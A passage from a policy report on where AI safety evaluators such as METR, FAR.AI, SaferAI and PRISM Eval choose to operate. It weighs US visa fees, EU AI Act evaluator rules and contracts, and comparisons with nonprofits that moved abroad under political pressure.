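The charge covered cap-exempt employers. The law firm Ogletree Deakins read the proclamation that way, and according to a legal note on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles, USCIS's October 2025 guidance did not treat universities or exempt nonprofits differently. METR would therefore have owed $100,000 for the researcher from Warsaw, but nothing for a Polish student finishing a doctorate at UC Berkeley if she could change her status from inside the United States.

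At the end of November 2026 the government could not collect the $100,000 H-1B visa fee, but the dispute was not over. A federal judge in Massachusetts ruled against the fee on 8 June 2026. Four days later, the University of Michigan International Center (2026) told its staff and students that the ruling was on hold, so employers could again be made to pay. The hold later ended, and Law360's *1st Circ. Won't Stay Decision Blocking $100K H-1B Visa Fee* reports that an appeals court refused in July to suspend the ruling during the government's appeal.

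On 18 September Trump extended the $100,000 H-1B fee to 21 September 2027, and Mondaq's *Presidential Proclamation Extends $100K H-1B Fee* said that USCIS might start collecting it at once despite the earlier ruling. On 30 September a second federal judge, in California, blocked the fee, including the extension. By late October USCIS had begun approving some petitions without payment, according to Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump’s $100,000 fee*, although others were stuck past the agency's deadline. The government has appealed against both rulings. Business Today's *H 1B $100,000 fee update US approves petitions without payment* says that USCIS intends to collect the money if the courts lift their orders.

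An employer that cannot afford the visa fee has to plan as though it might come back. Two California school districts were doing this even though neither had to pay the fee at the time. Davies and Mochernak (2026), in *California schools back off from hiring foreign teachers over visa fee uncertainty*, reported on 30 November that the Long Beach district would not recruit abroad while it was unclear whether the fee would return. The Corona-Norco district, which had hired nine Mandarin teachers from China and Taiwan in three years, was turning to people who already had permission to work.

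METR is much better placed than a school to pay the $100,000 H-1B fee. At the salaries METR advertised in March 2026, the fee is 20% to 35% of a researcher's annual pay, or 7% to 12% if spread over three years. METR could probably afford that for an exceptional candidate, though it would make a foreign applicant somewhat less attractive than an equally good one already in the country. METR kept the visa offer in its 2026 advertisements. Few employers of any kind have paid the fee. *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee requirement for another year* (Caldwell, 2026) reports that just over 700 petitions included the payment in the first year.

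In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security separately proposed a $103,625 fee that could make the exemption a bigger advantage. The fee could take effect as early as March 2027. Caldwell reports that it would apply to all petitions under the annual quota, wherever the worker lives. Nonprofit evaluators with cap-exempt status would avoid it, unlike evaluators that are companies.

| Who is hiring, and whom | September 2025 charge, if the courts restore it | Fee proposed in August 2026 |
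|---|---|---|
| Cap-exempt nonprofit, researcher living abroad | $100,000 | None |
| Cap-exempt nonprofit, foreign student already in the US | None | None |
| Company, researcher living abroad | $100,000 | $103,625 |
| Company, foreign student already in the US | None | $103,625 |

If the government loses its appeals and adopts the new fee, federal visa policy will favour evaluators that stay American charities over those that become companies. METR would then have another reason to remain an American charity, even though many charities fear the administration.

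### FAR.AI's first office abroad

FAR.AI, founded in 2022, researches how to make advanced AI trustworthy and secure, tests models by attacking them, and runs workshops and fellowships. On 29 July 2026 it announced that it had opened an office in Singapore, which it calls its Asia Center of Excellence. It plans to use the office for research, events and partnerships across the Asia-Pacific region.

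FAR.AI already worked with two Singaporean government agencies. It is working with the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates and promotes the technology and media industries, to test how persuasive chatbots can be, with attention to the effect on vulnerable users. Its earlier work with the Cyber Security Agency on the security of AI agents included a discussion paper presented at a Singapore conference in 2025. FAR.AI also has research ties with the National University of Singapore's AI institute through Mohan Kankanhalli, a professor there.

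Edward Yee, FAR.AI's chief growth officer, called Singapore "a natural home" for the office and praised its "technical ambition, institutional depth, and serious commitment to responsible AI". FAR.AI also mentioned Singapore's ability to bring government, universities and industry together, and its growing role in international discussions of AI governance. An official from each agency welcomed the collaboration.

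In its announcement, FAR.AI did not say how many people would work in Singapore. An office of two or three could keep up relationships and organize events, while one of fifteen could run its own research programme. FAR.AI also did not say whether the office belongs to a new Singaporean company or is a branch of the American charity. A branch is legally part of its parent, so a court order against the charity in California, or a debt it owed, would also apply to the branch. A separate company could have its own board, contracts and bank account.

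### Government work without a local office

Almost six months before the Singapore announcement, FAR.AI had won a larger government assignment without having an office abroad. On 3 February 2026, it announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it to lead research on whether AI models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The three-year project supports enforcement of the EU's AI Act.

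FAR.AI and its partners will hold workshops with the AI Office to describe how an attack might unfold and identify which model abilities should cause concern. They will then build tests for those abilities, try to get dangerous help from advanced models, and brief officials as new models and incidents appear. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on another part of the tender, which deals with AI systems that manipulate people.

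The consortium's other full members are SaferAI, a French group, and SecureBio, an American nonprofit that studies biological threats. GovAI is among the subcontractors. SecureBio (2026) describes the European award as its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The AI Office evidently did not require the lead contractor to have its own European office. METR's contract with the same office supports this, since METR does that work from Berkeley. However, FAR.AI had European partners who could attend meetings in Brussels, so it arguably borrowed a local presence for the larger contract, and an American evaluator without such partners might have a harder time. That caveat does not apply to FAR.AI's early work in Singapore, where the security paper and the university ties came before the office.

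Government work can therefore give an organization a reason to want an office near officials, but it seldom makes one necessary. FAR.AI put its office in Singapore, where it was still building relationships, and handled a three-year European contract remotely. It has not explained why Singapore came first, but the reason may be that a signed contract already obliges both sides to talk, while a looser collaboration depends more on people meeting regularly.

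### Fear of Washington or ordinary growth

None of the reasons FAR.AI gave concern American politics. This is only weak evidence that politics played no part, because criticism of Washington would have been out of place in an announcement in which two foreign agencies welcomed a new partner. METR does not appear to have given a public reason for staying in Berkeley, but its advertisements suggest practical ones.

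The timing is more informative for METR. It was recruiting for in-person work in Berkeley and offering cap-exempt visas in the autumn of 2024, before Trump returned to office, and it was doing the same two years later. FAR.AI's timing does not rule out a political motive. Its only dated work in Singapore is from 2025, after the change of president, although Yee said FAR.AI had been building relationships there "for some time". It probably planned the office while the $100,000 charge was in force.

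Visas are the most plausible political reason for the Singapore office. In early 2026, a nonprofit had to pay a large sum to bring a researcher from Jakarta or Bangalore to Berkeley. It could avoid that expense by employing the researcher in Singapore, which has its own work permits. If this was FAR.AI's reason, it would be expected to advertise research jobs in Singapore to people it would once have brought to California. Visas probably had little to do with the decision if most of the office's staff turn out to manage partnerships and events.

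METR still offers new staff help with relocating to the Bay Area, even though the federal government is asking it questions. FAR.AI has expanded to Singapore but kept its American base. In mid-2025, after Trump's return, it had held a two-day conference in Washington for more than 150 researchers and policymakers, organized with the RAND Corporation and two think tanks there. This suggests that it was not trying to avoid federal attention.

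The way FAR.AI opened its Singapore office also fits expansion better than protection against political risk. A nonprofit that only wanted a safe place for its money could register a company quietly, and would gain nothing from a launch with government officials. If FAR.AI did set up a separate company, it may have gained some protection whatever its purpose.

METR would almost certainly have been in Berkeley under any president. FAR.AI's case is less certain, but its government and university partners in Singapore are reason enough to open there, even without a political threat. The two organizations' work explains the difference between them better than political risk does. METR's most valuable work depends on a few companies within an hour of its office, while FAR.AI also works with government agencies in Europe and Asia.

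The comparison does not show that METR considers the political risk small. METR may be worried about the inquiry and still stay, because moving would mean losing the access and visas its work depends on. An evaluator in that position might sensibly take precautions that wouldn't appear in job advertisements, such as building a reserve fund or hiring a lawyer.

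## Evaluators in Paris and Brussels and the EU AI Act

A small cluster of AI safety groups works in Paris and Brussels, although FAR.AI does its European Commission work from California. The founders' careers explain the Paris groups' location at least as well as the more obvious reason, the EU AI Act, which makes the developers of the most capable models answer to a regulator in Brussels.

### Who works there

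SaferAI is a Paris nonprofit that develops methods for auditing AI companies and managing the risks of their models. Siméon Campos appears to have started it in 2023. According to the Foresight Institute's *Simeon Campos*, he previously co-founded EffiSciences, a French nonprofit that trained hundreds of students in AI safety, and he helps write risk management standards at the European and international standards bodies. SaferAI does not publish a full list of its funders, but it told an appraiser on Manifund, a website where donors back small projects, that its money came from several institutions and individuals in the wider AI safety field.

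The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) also came out of EffiSciences. According to its appeal on Manifund, it raised its first $150,000 while EffiSciences was still its legal home and it had not yet registered as a separate nonprofit. *Announcing CeSIA the French Center for AI Safety* describes a team of eight employees and three freelancers. They teach, advise the French government on a national evaluation laboratory, and build benchmarks for systems that monitor AI models.

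PRISM Eval is a start-up in Paris that tests how advanced models behave. Like Apollo, it is a company, so it can sell its tests and raise investment. Its chief executive, Nicolas Miailhe, co-founded The Future Society, an AI policy group, at Harvard in 2014. He ran it until December 2023, according to MATS's *Nico Miailhe*. He probably started PRISM Eval around the time he left, which would make it a little under three years old.

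In Brussels, the best-known presence is the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit founded in 2014 that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology. It does not test models, but it compares AI companies' safety practices and publishes a newsletter on the AI Act every two weeks. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* came out in 2025, so the series began around 2022, long before Donald Trump returned to office.

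The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is a harder case. According to its Surf Wiki article, it was founded in 2024, is based in Paris, and has the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell as its president. Its founders, who mostly work in the United States, may have chosen France with that year's American election in mind, or they may have wanted to be in Paris for the French government's AI summit in February 2025.

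SaferAI, CeSIA and PRISM Eval do not appear to have publicly explained why they chose Paris. The Future of Life Institute does not seem to have explained its choice of Brussels either, although a group that wants to influence EU law has an obvious reason to be there.

### The duty to bring in outsiders

Article 55(1)(b) of the AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable models, meaning harms serious enough to affect the whole EU. The Act presumes that a model carries such risks if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The article does not require companies to hire outside testers.

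That demand comes from a code of practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission and published in July 2025. Signing is optional. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says a company may show compliance with the Act in another way. Meta refused to sign, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report that draws on Politico.

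Companies that did sign must have qualified, independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) sets out two exemptions, one for a company that has already shown its model to be about as safe as one assessed before, and one for a company that has made reasonable efforts to find an evaluator and failed. Evaluators need technical expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. The company must give them adequate access, including to the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators need that version because testing a model that refuses dangerous requests reveals little about what it could do for somebody who got past the refusals.

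The number of evaluators has some legal effect because of the exemption for failed searches. If only three groups in the world are qualified and all three are busy, a company can look for one, fail and rely on its own tests. Each additional qualified group makes the exemption harder to claim. A new evaluator would therefore strengthen the rule even if no company ever hired it, whether it was in Paris or Toronto.

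The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. Since then, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, as *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) describes. Companies that refuse risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual revenue.

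Martino Lena objects that companies still make many of the judgements that matter, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. This also limits how much work the law creates for outsiders. A company could hire an independent evaluator, give it a narrow question and two weeks, and fairly claim to have met the commitment.

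### An evaluator need not be European

The code's conditions for evaluators, as the Future of Life Institute summarizes them, don't mention where evaluators must be established. The AI Office is now developing a system for scoring evaluators, and its published criteria don't mention location either. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* lists expertise in the relevant risk, skill in evaluation, and freedom from the AI company's managerial, financial or operational influence. The office tested its proposal with 19 organizations in an online workshop in July 2026. It said its views could change, so it could still add a location rule.

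The independence criterion could even favour some foreign evaluators. METR takes no money from AI companies, so it might score better than a Paris start-up that earned most of its income from one developer. The participants suggested changes to how financial independence is scored, among other points.

People based outside the EU could also help write its rules. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists GovAI's Markus Anderljung, who worked in Britain, as a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the safety chapter.

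A European address is more useful for work on standards. People generally join the European standards bodies through a member country's national body, so a French nonprofit can join more easily than a Californian one. SaferAI's founder works on standards, so the group may benefit more from being legally based in France than it would if it only did testing.

### Who won the AI Office's contracts

The AI Office also buys help directly. In 2025 it issued a €9.08 million tender, in six lots, for technical assistance in enforcing the Act. Under the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the contractor for each of five types of risk must provide workshops, tests and briefings like those FAR.AI is providing on weapons. The contractor must also be ready to carry out larger studies on request, such as measuring how much a model helps people complete a dangerous task. The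 sixth lot is for software to test AI agents.

| Lot | Value | Who won it |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI, with SecureBio and SaferAI |
| Cyberattacks | €2 million | Capgemini, with Wavestone and France's national testing laboratory |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million | Lead contractor unclear |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | Lead contractor unclear; FAR.AI is a subcontractor |
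| Risks to society, such as discrimination | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group, with TNO, Algorithm Audit and others |
| Software for testing agents | €1.08 million | Lead contractor unclear |

The entry for cyberattacks is inferred from matching tasks, because ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* reported the award in November 2026 without naming the tender. Technopolis Group, a policy consultancy that earlier helped the AI Office prepare the code of practice, will work on its lot until the end of 2028. Its partners include the Dutch research organization TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford.

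SaferAI is the only Paris safety group among the known winners, and an American nonprofit leads its consortium. The contracts on cyberattacks and risks to society went to consultancies, which have much more practice bidding for public work. Winning a public tender requires financial records, reference projects and staff who can spend weeks on paperwork. A group with fewer than about 15 people would usually need a larger partner.

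The sums are also too small to support an organization. Six organizations are sharing the €1.8 million for work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks over three years. If they split it equally, each would get €100,000 a year, roughly the cost of one researcher. If all six lots run for three years, the whole tender comes to about €3 million a year, less than a twentieth of the annual budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. Contractors will also give their tests to the Commission, which will keep them private. Secrecy is reasonable, because a company that had seen a test could train its model to pass it, but it prevents evaluators from publishing the tests to build their reputations or selling them to other clients.

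### European law, founders or American politics

SaferAI, PRISM Eval, the Future of Life Institute's European work and the effort that became CeSIA all seem to predate the American election of November 2024. CeSIA may have registered separately after the election, but its team was already together in Paris. It would be hard to argue that any of them went to Europe because the United States had become less attractive under Trump. Only the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI has a date that leaves this possibility open. Miailhe did go from The Future Society, which began at Harvard, to an organization in Paris, but he left while Joe Biden was president.

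European law best explains why the Future of Life Institute has staff in Brussels. They began writing about the AI Act while the EU was still negotiating it, and their work would make little sense in California.

The Paris groups owe more to their founders. Campos helped build a training network for French students before he started SaferAI, and CeSIA grew out of the same network. They could hire people they had taught, work in French and approach a government whose ministries were nearby. The AI Act gave them work once they were there. CeSIA contributed to the code of practice, and Campos to the standards. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* reported that the code's first draft, published in November 2024, called for testing by outside experts. Both groups were already at work by then, so neither needed the code in order to exist.

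Miailhe could have founded PRISM Eval because he expected the Act to create a market for evaluations. He had spent years on European AI policy, and he left The Future Society in the same month that EU negotiators reached political agreement on the Act. That motive would explain why he started the company when he did, but not why it is in Paris, since the same customers could buy tests from a company in London.

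Capgemini and Wavestone show the clearest response to European law among the organizations that have moved into this work since the election. Both large consulting firms were already in France, and a Commission contract brought them into testing AI models.

### What the location costs

Most frontier AI companies do their main research in the Bay Area or London, although several have offices in Paris. Even an EU agency can wait months for access to a model. Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its launch but waited five months for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic agreed in principle in June and handed over the model in September, a month after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The Commission would not say whether political pressure was decisive.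 A nonprofit without that pressure behind it would probably wait longer.

Embedded evaluation makes the distance matter more. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the AI companies, according to Martino Lena. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, the AI Office invited experts to an online workshop in January on how embedded evaluators should work. It asked for views on their access to unreleased models, training data and incident records, on what they may publish, and on whether individual evaluators should rotate or observe a cooling-off period. It gave as examples proposals by Apollo and the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, and a paper by GovAI. If the EU came to expect embedded evaluation, European law would lead evaluators to work in San Francisco.

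Money is scarcer too. CeSIA's first $150,000 was less than a fifth of Open Philanthropy's first grant to LISA's London office. SaferAI's donors come from the wider AI safety field, where most large funders are American, so it is probably exposed to a US ban on foreign grants, as LISA is.

Groups that count on the Act for work also depend on how firmly the Commission enforces it. According to tportal, the unit responsible for the most capable models had only 37 officials when its powers began. It had struggled to hire and had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. Its new head, Matthieu Delescluse, told a FAR.AI event in London that the Commission had ways to make companies use the best available evaluation methods.

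The EU has postponed parts of the Act. Duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, now start in December 2027 and August 2028. The delay does not apply to the rules for the most capable models, so it has little direct effect on SaferAI and PRISM Eval. But Clubic notes that the Commission agreed to lighten parts of the Act to help European firms compete, and that the United States treats European technology rules as a trade issue. If Washington won concessions on the rules for advanced models, evaluators in Paris would lose work because of an American decision, even though their staff and legal registration are in France.

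## Nonprofits outside AI safety that did set up abroad for political reasons

The AI safety groups in London, Berkeley, Singapore and Paris seem to have chosen their locations mostly for reasons other than political risk. We can compare them with three organizations in other fields that decided to move or expand abroad because of political risk and explained why. The Open Society Foundations moved staff out of Hungary in 2018, the RISC-V Foundation moved its legal home out of the United States in 2020, and the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) decided in 2025 to set up a second entity in Britain.

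### Open Society's staff leave Budapest

George Soros, a Hungarian-born American financier, opened his first foundation in Hungary in 1984. It grew into the Open Society Foundations, a New York-based network that funds human rights, independent media and education in many countries. By 2018 it employed more than 100 people in Budapest, who ran many of its international programmes.

For several years, Viktor Orbán's government had campaigned against Soros and the groups he funded. Veronika Móra, who directs the Ökotárs foundation in Budapest, says in *How US nonprofits can defend themselves* (Abrahams, 2026) that the pressure began with smear campaigns and financial investigations of particular groups, followed in 2017 by a law aimed at those that received foreign money. Early in 2018 the government proposed a package of bills that it called "Stop Soros". Under this version, groups that helped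 migrants would have needed a licence and had to pay a tax on foreign donations. Orbán won re-election that April.

On 15 May 2018, about five weeks after Hungary's election, Open Society announced that it was moving its Budapest-based international operations and staff to Berlin. It blamed growing repression in Hungary and mentioned the coming bills, a version of which parliament passed in June. The foundation had worked in Budapest for more than 30 years and had no obvious commercial reason to move to Berlin, where staff and offices cost more. It would almost certainly have stayed under a friendlier government.

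When Open Society moved its staff out of Hungary, it kept its headquarters in New York and its American funding, and said it would continue to fund groups in Hungary. The move protected its employees from Hungarian officials, but officials could still target the Hungarian groups it funded.

Central European University, which Soros also founded, left Budapest soon afterwards. Its New York State charter kept its degrees valid but could not secure its right to teach in Budapest, because a 2017 Hungarian law required foreign universities to have a campus in their home country, among other conditions. In December 2018 the university announced it would move its American degree programmes to Vienna. The EU's highest court ruled against the law in October 2020, after the university had moved.

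Many Hungarian groups stayed and organized. Móra helped found Civilizáció, a coalition that formally came together after the 2017 law. Its members advised each other on handling visits from the tax authority and protecting their computers. Hungary eventually withdrew the law after the EU took the case to court, and Móra believes the protests helped. A foundation can run programmes in other countries from Berlin as well as from Budapest, but a group that serves people in Hungary has to be there.

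### RISC-V's new legal home

RISC-V is an open standard for the basic instructions a computer chip can carry out. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began it in 2010, and anyone can design chips around it without paying for a licence. The RISC-V Foundation, an American nonprofit created in 2015, maintained the standard for its members, which included Chinese, European and American companies.

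In May 2019 the US government restricted exports to Huawei, a Chinese technology company. Companies that had invested in RISC-V had reason to wonder whether it could cut them off from the American RISC-V Foundation too. That November the foundation's chief executive, Calista Redmond, told Reuters that members around the world would be more comfortable if it were not incorporated in the United States. In March 2020 the foundation became a Swiss association called RISC-V International.

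In its account of the move, the organization mentioned worries about political disruption to open collaboration. It also said that it was not responding to any one country, company, government or event, that the move did not get around existing restrictions, and that nothing would change for members. The account avoided blaming Washington, although the chief executive had openly described members' worry about the United States. Other organizations that describe a move in neutral terms may also have a political motive.

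RISC-V moved to protect its members' confidence that they could keep using the standard. It did not claim that it faced an audit or that officials were harassing its staff. Moving also put less at risk for RISC-V than it would for a charity, because RISC-V relied on membership fees rather than donors who wanted a tax deduction. Its closest equivalent in AI safety would be a body that set testing standards for developers in several rival countries. A Chinese developer could care a good deal about whether such a body was American.

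Incorporating in Switzerland did not remove the political risk to RISC-V. In 2023 members of Congress from both parties urged the Biden administration to restrict American companies' work on RISC-V, which they feared was helping China. Such a rule would bind American companies and citizens no matter where the standard's owner was registered. The June 2026 rule on Anthropic's models had a similar reach because it applied to people by nationality.

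RISC-V's move required a new registration, which was far less disruptive than finding a new place for researchers to live and work, as MIRI considered doing before it decided in 2021 to stay in the Bay Area.

### The Committee to Protect Journalists' British body

CPJ's board approved a British entity in April 2025 in response to reports that the White House was considering executive orders against nonprofits in several fields, including media freedom. No order against press freedom groups existed at the time. Open Society had much firmer evidence when it decided to leave Hungary, because the government had published bills named after Soros.

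CPJ had also long wanted to raise more money abroad. By June 2025 it had asked a British law firm to create the entity but had not chosen a legal form, according to Rao. CPJ was still setting it up in October, when Abrahams reported on US nonprofits looking abroad.

CPJ does not appear to have announced since then that the British body is operating. Committee to Protect Journalists' *UK / Europe & Central Asia* includes a statement issued in London on 13 November 2026 about two Iranians convicted of spying on journalists, but CPJ can work there without a separate British charity. A recent appeal, Committee to Protect Journalists' *Donate to IPFA Knight Match*, mentions only its American 501(c)(3) status. This is weak evidence that the British body doesn't exist, since the appeal may have been aimed at American donors.

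CPJ may have delayed the plan because the executive orders it feared did not arrive, or it may have registered an entity and left it idle. An entity meant purely as insurance would not need a donation page or much publicity. If CPJ had mainly wanted to raise money in Britain, we might expect it to have advertised the entity by now.

Russia's justice ministry did take formal action against CPJ in the meantime, labelling it "undesirable" on 28 April 2026. Russia uses this designation to ban foreign groups from operating there, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *RCFP and partners denounce Russia's designation of CPJ as 'undesirable'*. Less than a month earlier, CPJ had spoken up for another press freedom group that had received the same label. A British entity could not have preserved CPJ's access to Russia.

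### What the law firms counted

Law firms' reports suggest that many other US nonprofits considered what CPJ did. The Toronto charity lawyer Mark Blumberg told Abrahams that the number of US nonprofits retaining a Canadian firm to set up Canadian affiliates rose tenfold over about eight months. The London firm Russell-Cooke reported a fivefold rise over six months, but only in inquiries, which are a weaker sign that a nonprofit will set up abroad than hiring a lawyer to do it.

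We can't tell from either figure how many organizations went abroad, because neither firm gave its starting number. A tenfold rise could mean going from two clients to 20 or from 20 to 200. Jonathan Brinsden, a partner at the London firm Broadfield, told Rao in June 2025 that he had advised about a dozen US nonprofits in the previous six weeks, compared with one in the three months before that. That is roughly 26 times the earlier weekly rate, but the ratio would fall to 13 if he had advised one more nonprofit in the earlier period, so the count of about a dozen is more useful.

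Many inquiries probably don't result in a foreign entity. The lawyers warned that one brings tax complications and new regulation, and urged clients to decide first whether they needed it. Some of the interest came from people who had not yet founded anything. Blumberg said many groups that would once have formed an international charity in the United States were now hesitant to do so. If they set up elsewhere, they would not be counted as moving, because they had no American organization to move.

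Other nonprofits considered or planned precautions that did not necessarily involve leaving the United States. The director of a climate group was looking at ways to hold money outside the country, according to Talking Points Memo's *How the Trump Admin Has Sown Fear Among Progressive Nonprofits*. A group that supports fiscal sponsorship planned to put each project into its own limited liability company, so that an investigation of one would not endanger the others. That precaution requires no legal work abroad, and it is relevant to AI safety because Apollo and GovAI both spent their first years under fiscal sponsors.

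### What the US government has done since 2025

The Trump administration shut down USAID, the US foreign aid agency, and most of its programmes. Mintz adds that the loss of federal funding closed many nonprofits, and that some of those still receiving federal money had to certify that they ran no "illegal" diversity programmes, with heavy penalties for a false answer. These measures largely don't affect AI safety groups funded by private grants.

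The administration has also ordered investigations. On 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration, Trump told the attorney general to draw up a plan naming up to nine possible civil investigations for each federal agency. Foundations worth $500 million or more were among the possible targets. In September 2025, after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, he signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), which directed the IRS to make sure no tax-exempt group was financing political violence and to refer offenders to the Justice Department. On 4 December 2025, the attorney general issued a directive on how investigators should carry out the memorandum.

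For several months it was unclear how much would follow. Activists told Abrahams in January 2026 that there was a lot of fear but few binding restrictions on nonprofits. Devex's *NGOs say they’re under attack from Trump* had made much the same point, but noted that even orders with little legal force could affect access to federal funding and take up staff time. Mintz had seen no IRS action by May.

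The IRS had already begun to act. On 17 November 2026 the New York Times reported on an internal IRS memo that covered March to July. According to Talking Points Memo's summary, *A Peek at What We Still Don’t Know*, a dozen IRS officials had joined a task force created in response to Kirk's death. The IRS opened at least four criminal investigations of left-wing groups, referred at least four tax-exempt groups for possible audit, and assigned officials to nine grand juries, the panels that decide whether to bring federal charges.

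The memo does not explain why the IRS opened the investigations (Walker, 2026, *The IRS Has Launched at Least 4 Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups*), so it does not settle whether they were justified. FIRE, a free speech group, accepts in *IRS investigations raise new concerns about policing political speech* that some of the cases may involve real crimes. But it objects that the presidential memorandum treats views such as "anti-capitalism" as signs of political violence, which makes it hard to tell whether investigators are looking at conduct or opinions.

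The IRS manual does not allow the agency's criminal investigators to open a case because of someone's political affiliation, according to a former IRS fraud counsel in Mondaq's *Knock-Knock*. They are supposed to act on leads from other parts of the IRS, other agencies, informants or whistleblowers.

The Justice Department indicted the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group that tracks extremists, alleging that it defrauded donors by secretly paying informants. The group denies this. Florida's governor designated the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR), a Muslim civil rights group, as a terrorist organization. Common Dreams' *Trump Weighing Executive Order to Label Disliked Nonprofits as ‘Terrorist’ Groups* reported that CAIR stopped operating in the state in early November 2026. An American group can respond to a hostile state government by working in other states, but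 that would not help it against a federal designation.

### What it has only threatened

The most serious threat was a possible executive order that would suspend groups' tax exemptions by naming them as supporters of terrorism. Lee (2026) reported in *Draconian Trump Executive Order Could Strip Art Orgs of Nonprofit Status* that the order was still under consideration on 16 November 2026. It would rely on section 501(p) of the tax code, which dates from 2003. No president has used that section the way the administration is considering, according to the Wall Street Journal's account in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump weighs executive order targeting nonprofits over alleged terrorist ties*. Officials had worked on an order for months but might never finish it. The White House denied in April that anyone was drafting one, and in November it called talk of an order speculative.

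Officials appear to have taken the idea seriously. The UnPopulist quotes the Journal's report that they had consulted IRS experts and gone through nonprofits' bank records to help decide which groups to name. A group given the label would have to sue to show it has no terrorist links, and would lose its deductible donations in the meantime.

Nonprofits also worry that the IRS could revoke their exemptions under two older doctrines, one on violating public policy and one on illegal purposes. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld the loss of Bob Jones University's exemption because the university's ban on interracial dating conflicted with a fundamental public policy against racial discrimination in education. The illegality doctrine lets the IRS deny or revoke the exemption of a group with illegal purposes. Mintz explains that the administration could try to apply either doctrine to diversity programmes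 or support for immigrants, but that revocation would still require an audit. Testing AI models would be harder to describe as illegal or contrary to a settled public policy.

The reported ban on overseas grants does not appear to have become an order, but the uncertainty has affected grants into the US. The Children's Investment Fund Foundation stopped funding US groups, which Abrahams's interviewees gave as an example of complying in advance with a rule that nobody had made.

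Courts have limited some of the administration's actions. Mintz credits one legal group, Democracy Forward, with more than 400 successes in trial courts in 2025, although higher courts undid some of them. Congress may also become a check. The Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden and Warnock Probe Political Targeting of Non-Profits By Trump Officials* (2026) describes an inquiry two senators had already begun into the treatment of nonprofits, and Talking Points Memo expects the new Democratic majorities to investigate more thoroughly. That could reveal more, but the president will still control the IRS and the Justice Department.

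### AI safety groups in this picture

The groups that officials have publicly accused, charged or designated work mostly on civil rights, immigration, protest and Palestinian causes. Abrahams and Rao mention no AI safety group among the nonprofits seeking a base abroad, and Brinsden's clients worked mainly on international development and environmental and social causes. MIRI, Apollo, GovAI, METR and FAR.AI have not publicly described a foreign entity as protection against the US government. Other AI safety groups may have set up foreign entities for that purpose without it becoming known, since law firms do not publish their client lists.

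We also can't rule out that an AI safety group is under criminal investigation, because The New York Times saw only six of the memo's eight pages, and the missing two apparently named the four targets. But the task force seems to have concentrated on protests and political violence, so an AI evaluator in Berkeley would be an unlikely target. Task force officials reviewed the payment records of people arrested outside an immigration jail in New Jersey, and looked at businesses that they believed might be paying for the demonstrations.

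The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry includes METR, but it concerns the dangers of AI, so it is weak evidence that the campaign against left-leaning nonprofits has spread to AI safety.

Tatyana Margolin, who formerly worked on Eurasia for Open Society, told Abrahams that experience abroad shows "there's no area of work that's safe" once a government decides to treat nonprofits as a threat. AI safety nonprofits could become a target if their advice obstructed something the White House badly wanted. The White House memo attacking effective altruism suggests that some officials already think this way. However, the administration has also promoted independent evaluation of AI models, whereas it has not promoted the work of immigration activists.

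### How nonprofits usually respond to pressure

Organizations that move abroad attract attention, so it is easy to overestimate how common moving is. The political scientists Kendra Dupuy, James Ron and Aseem Prakash studied an earlier crackdown in Ethiopia, where a 2009 law barred groups that relied on foreign money from politically sensitive work. They found that most local human rights groups disappeared, while survivors changed how they presented themselves or switched to permitted subjects. They did not measure how many groups moved abroad, and the Ethiopian law was much harsher than anything in force in the United States.

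Some American groups and their funders have begun to adapt similarly. Margolin and her colleague Yelena Litvinov had seen funders reconsider their priorities to avoid becoming targets. Sidel (2026) writes in *An Outline of Selected Moves and Pressures Against the Sector* that government pressure has unsettled much of the sector, including organizations that officials have not singled out. The equivalent for an evaluator would be to drop a politically awkward line of research, which would be much harder for outsiders to notice than a new office in London.

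Other nonprofits are staying where they are and arguing back. In June 2026, American foundations and charities launched a large public relations campaign to defend their work (Pollard, 2026, *America's nonprofits and foundations launch huge PR campaign*). Móra's experience in Hungary suggests that this can help, because public support makes a group riskier for politicians to attack. She also advised groups to describe their own work rather than repeat the accusations against them.

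Litvinov recommends preparing for the loss of a legal entity without assuming that anyone has to emigrate. She and Margolin suggest asking what would happen if a bank account froze tomorrow, and whether staff could continue as freelancers or through a partner organization. Evaluators could use part of this advice. A METR researcher could keep writing papers at a university, but she might lose access to unreleased models, because AI companies give it to organizations they have vetted and signed agreements with.

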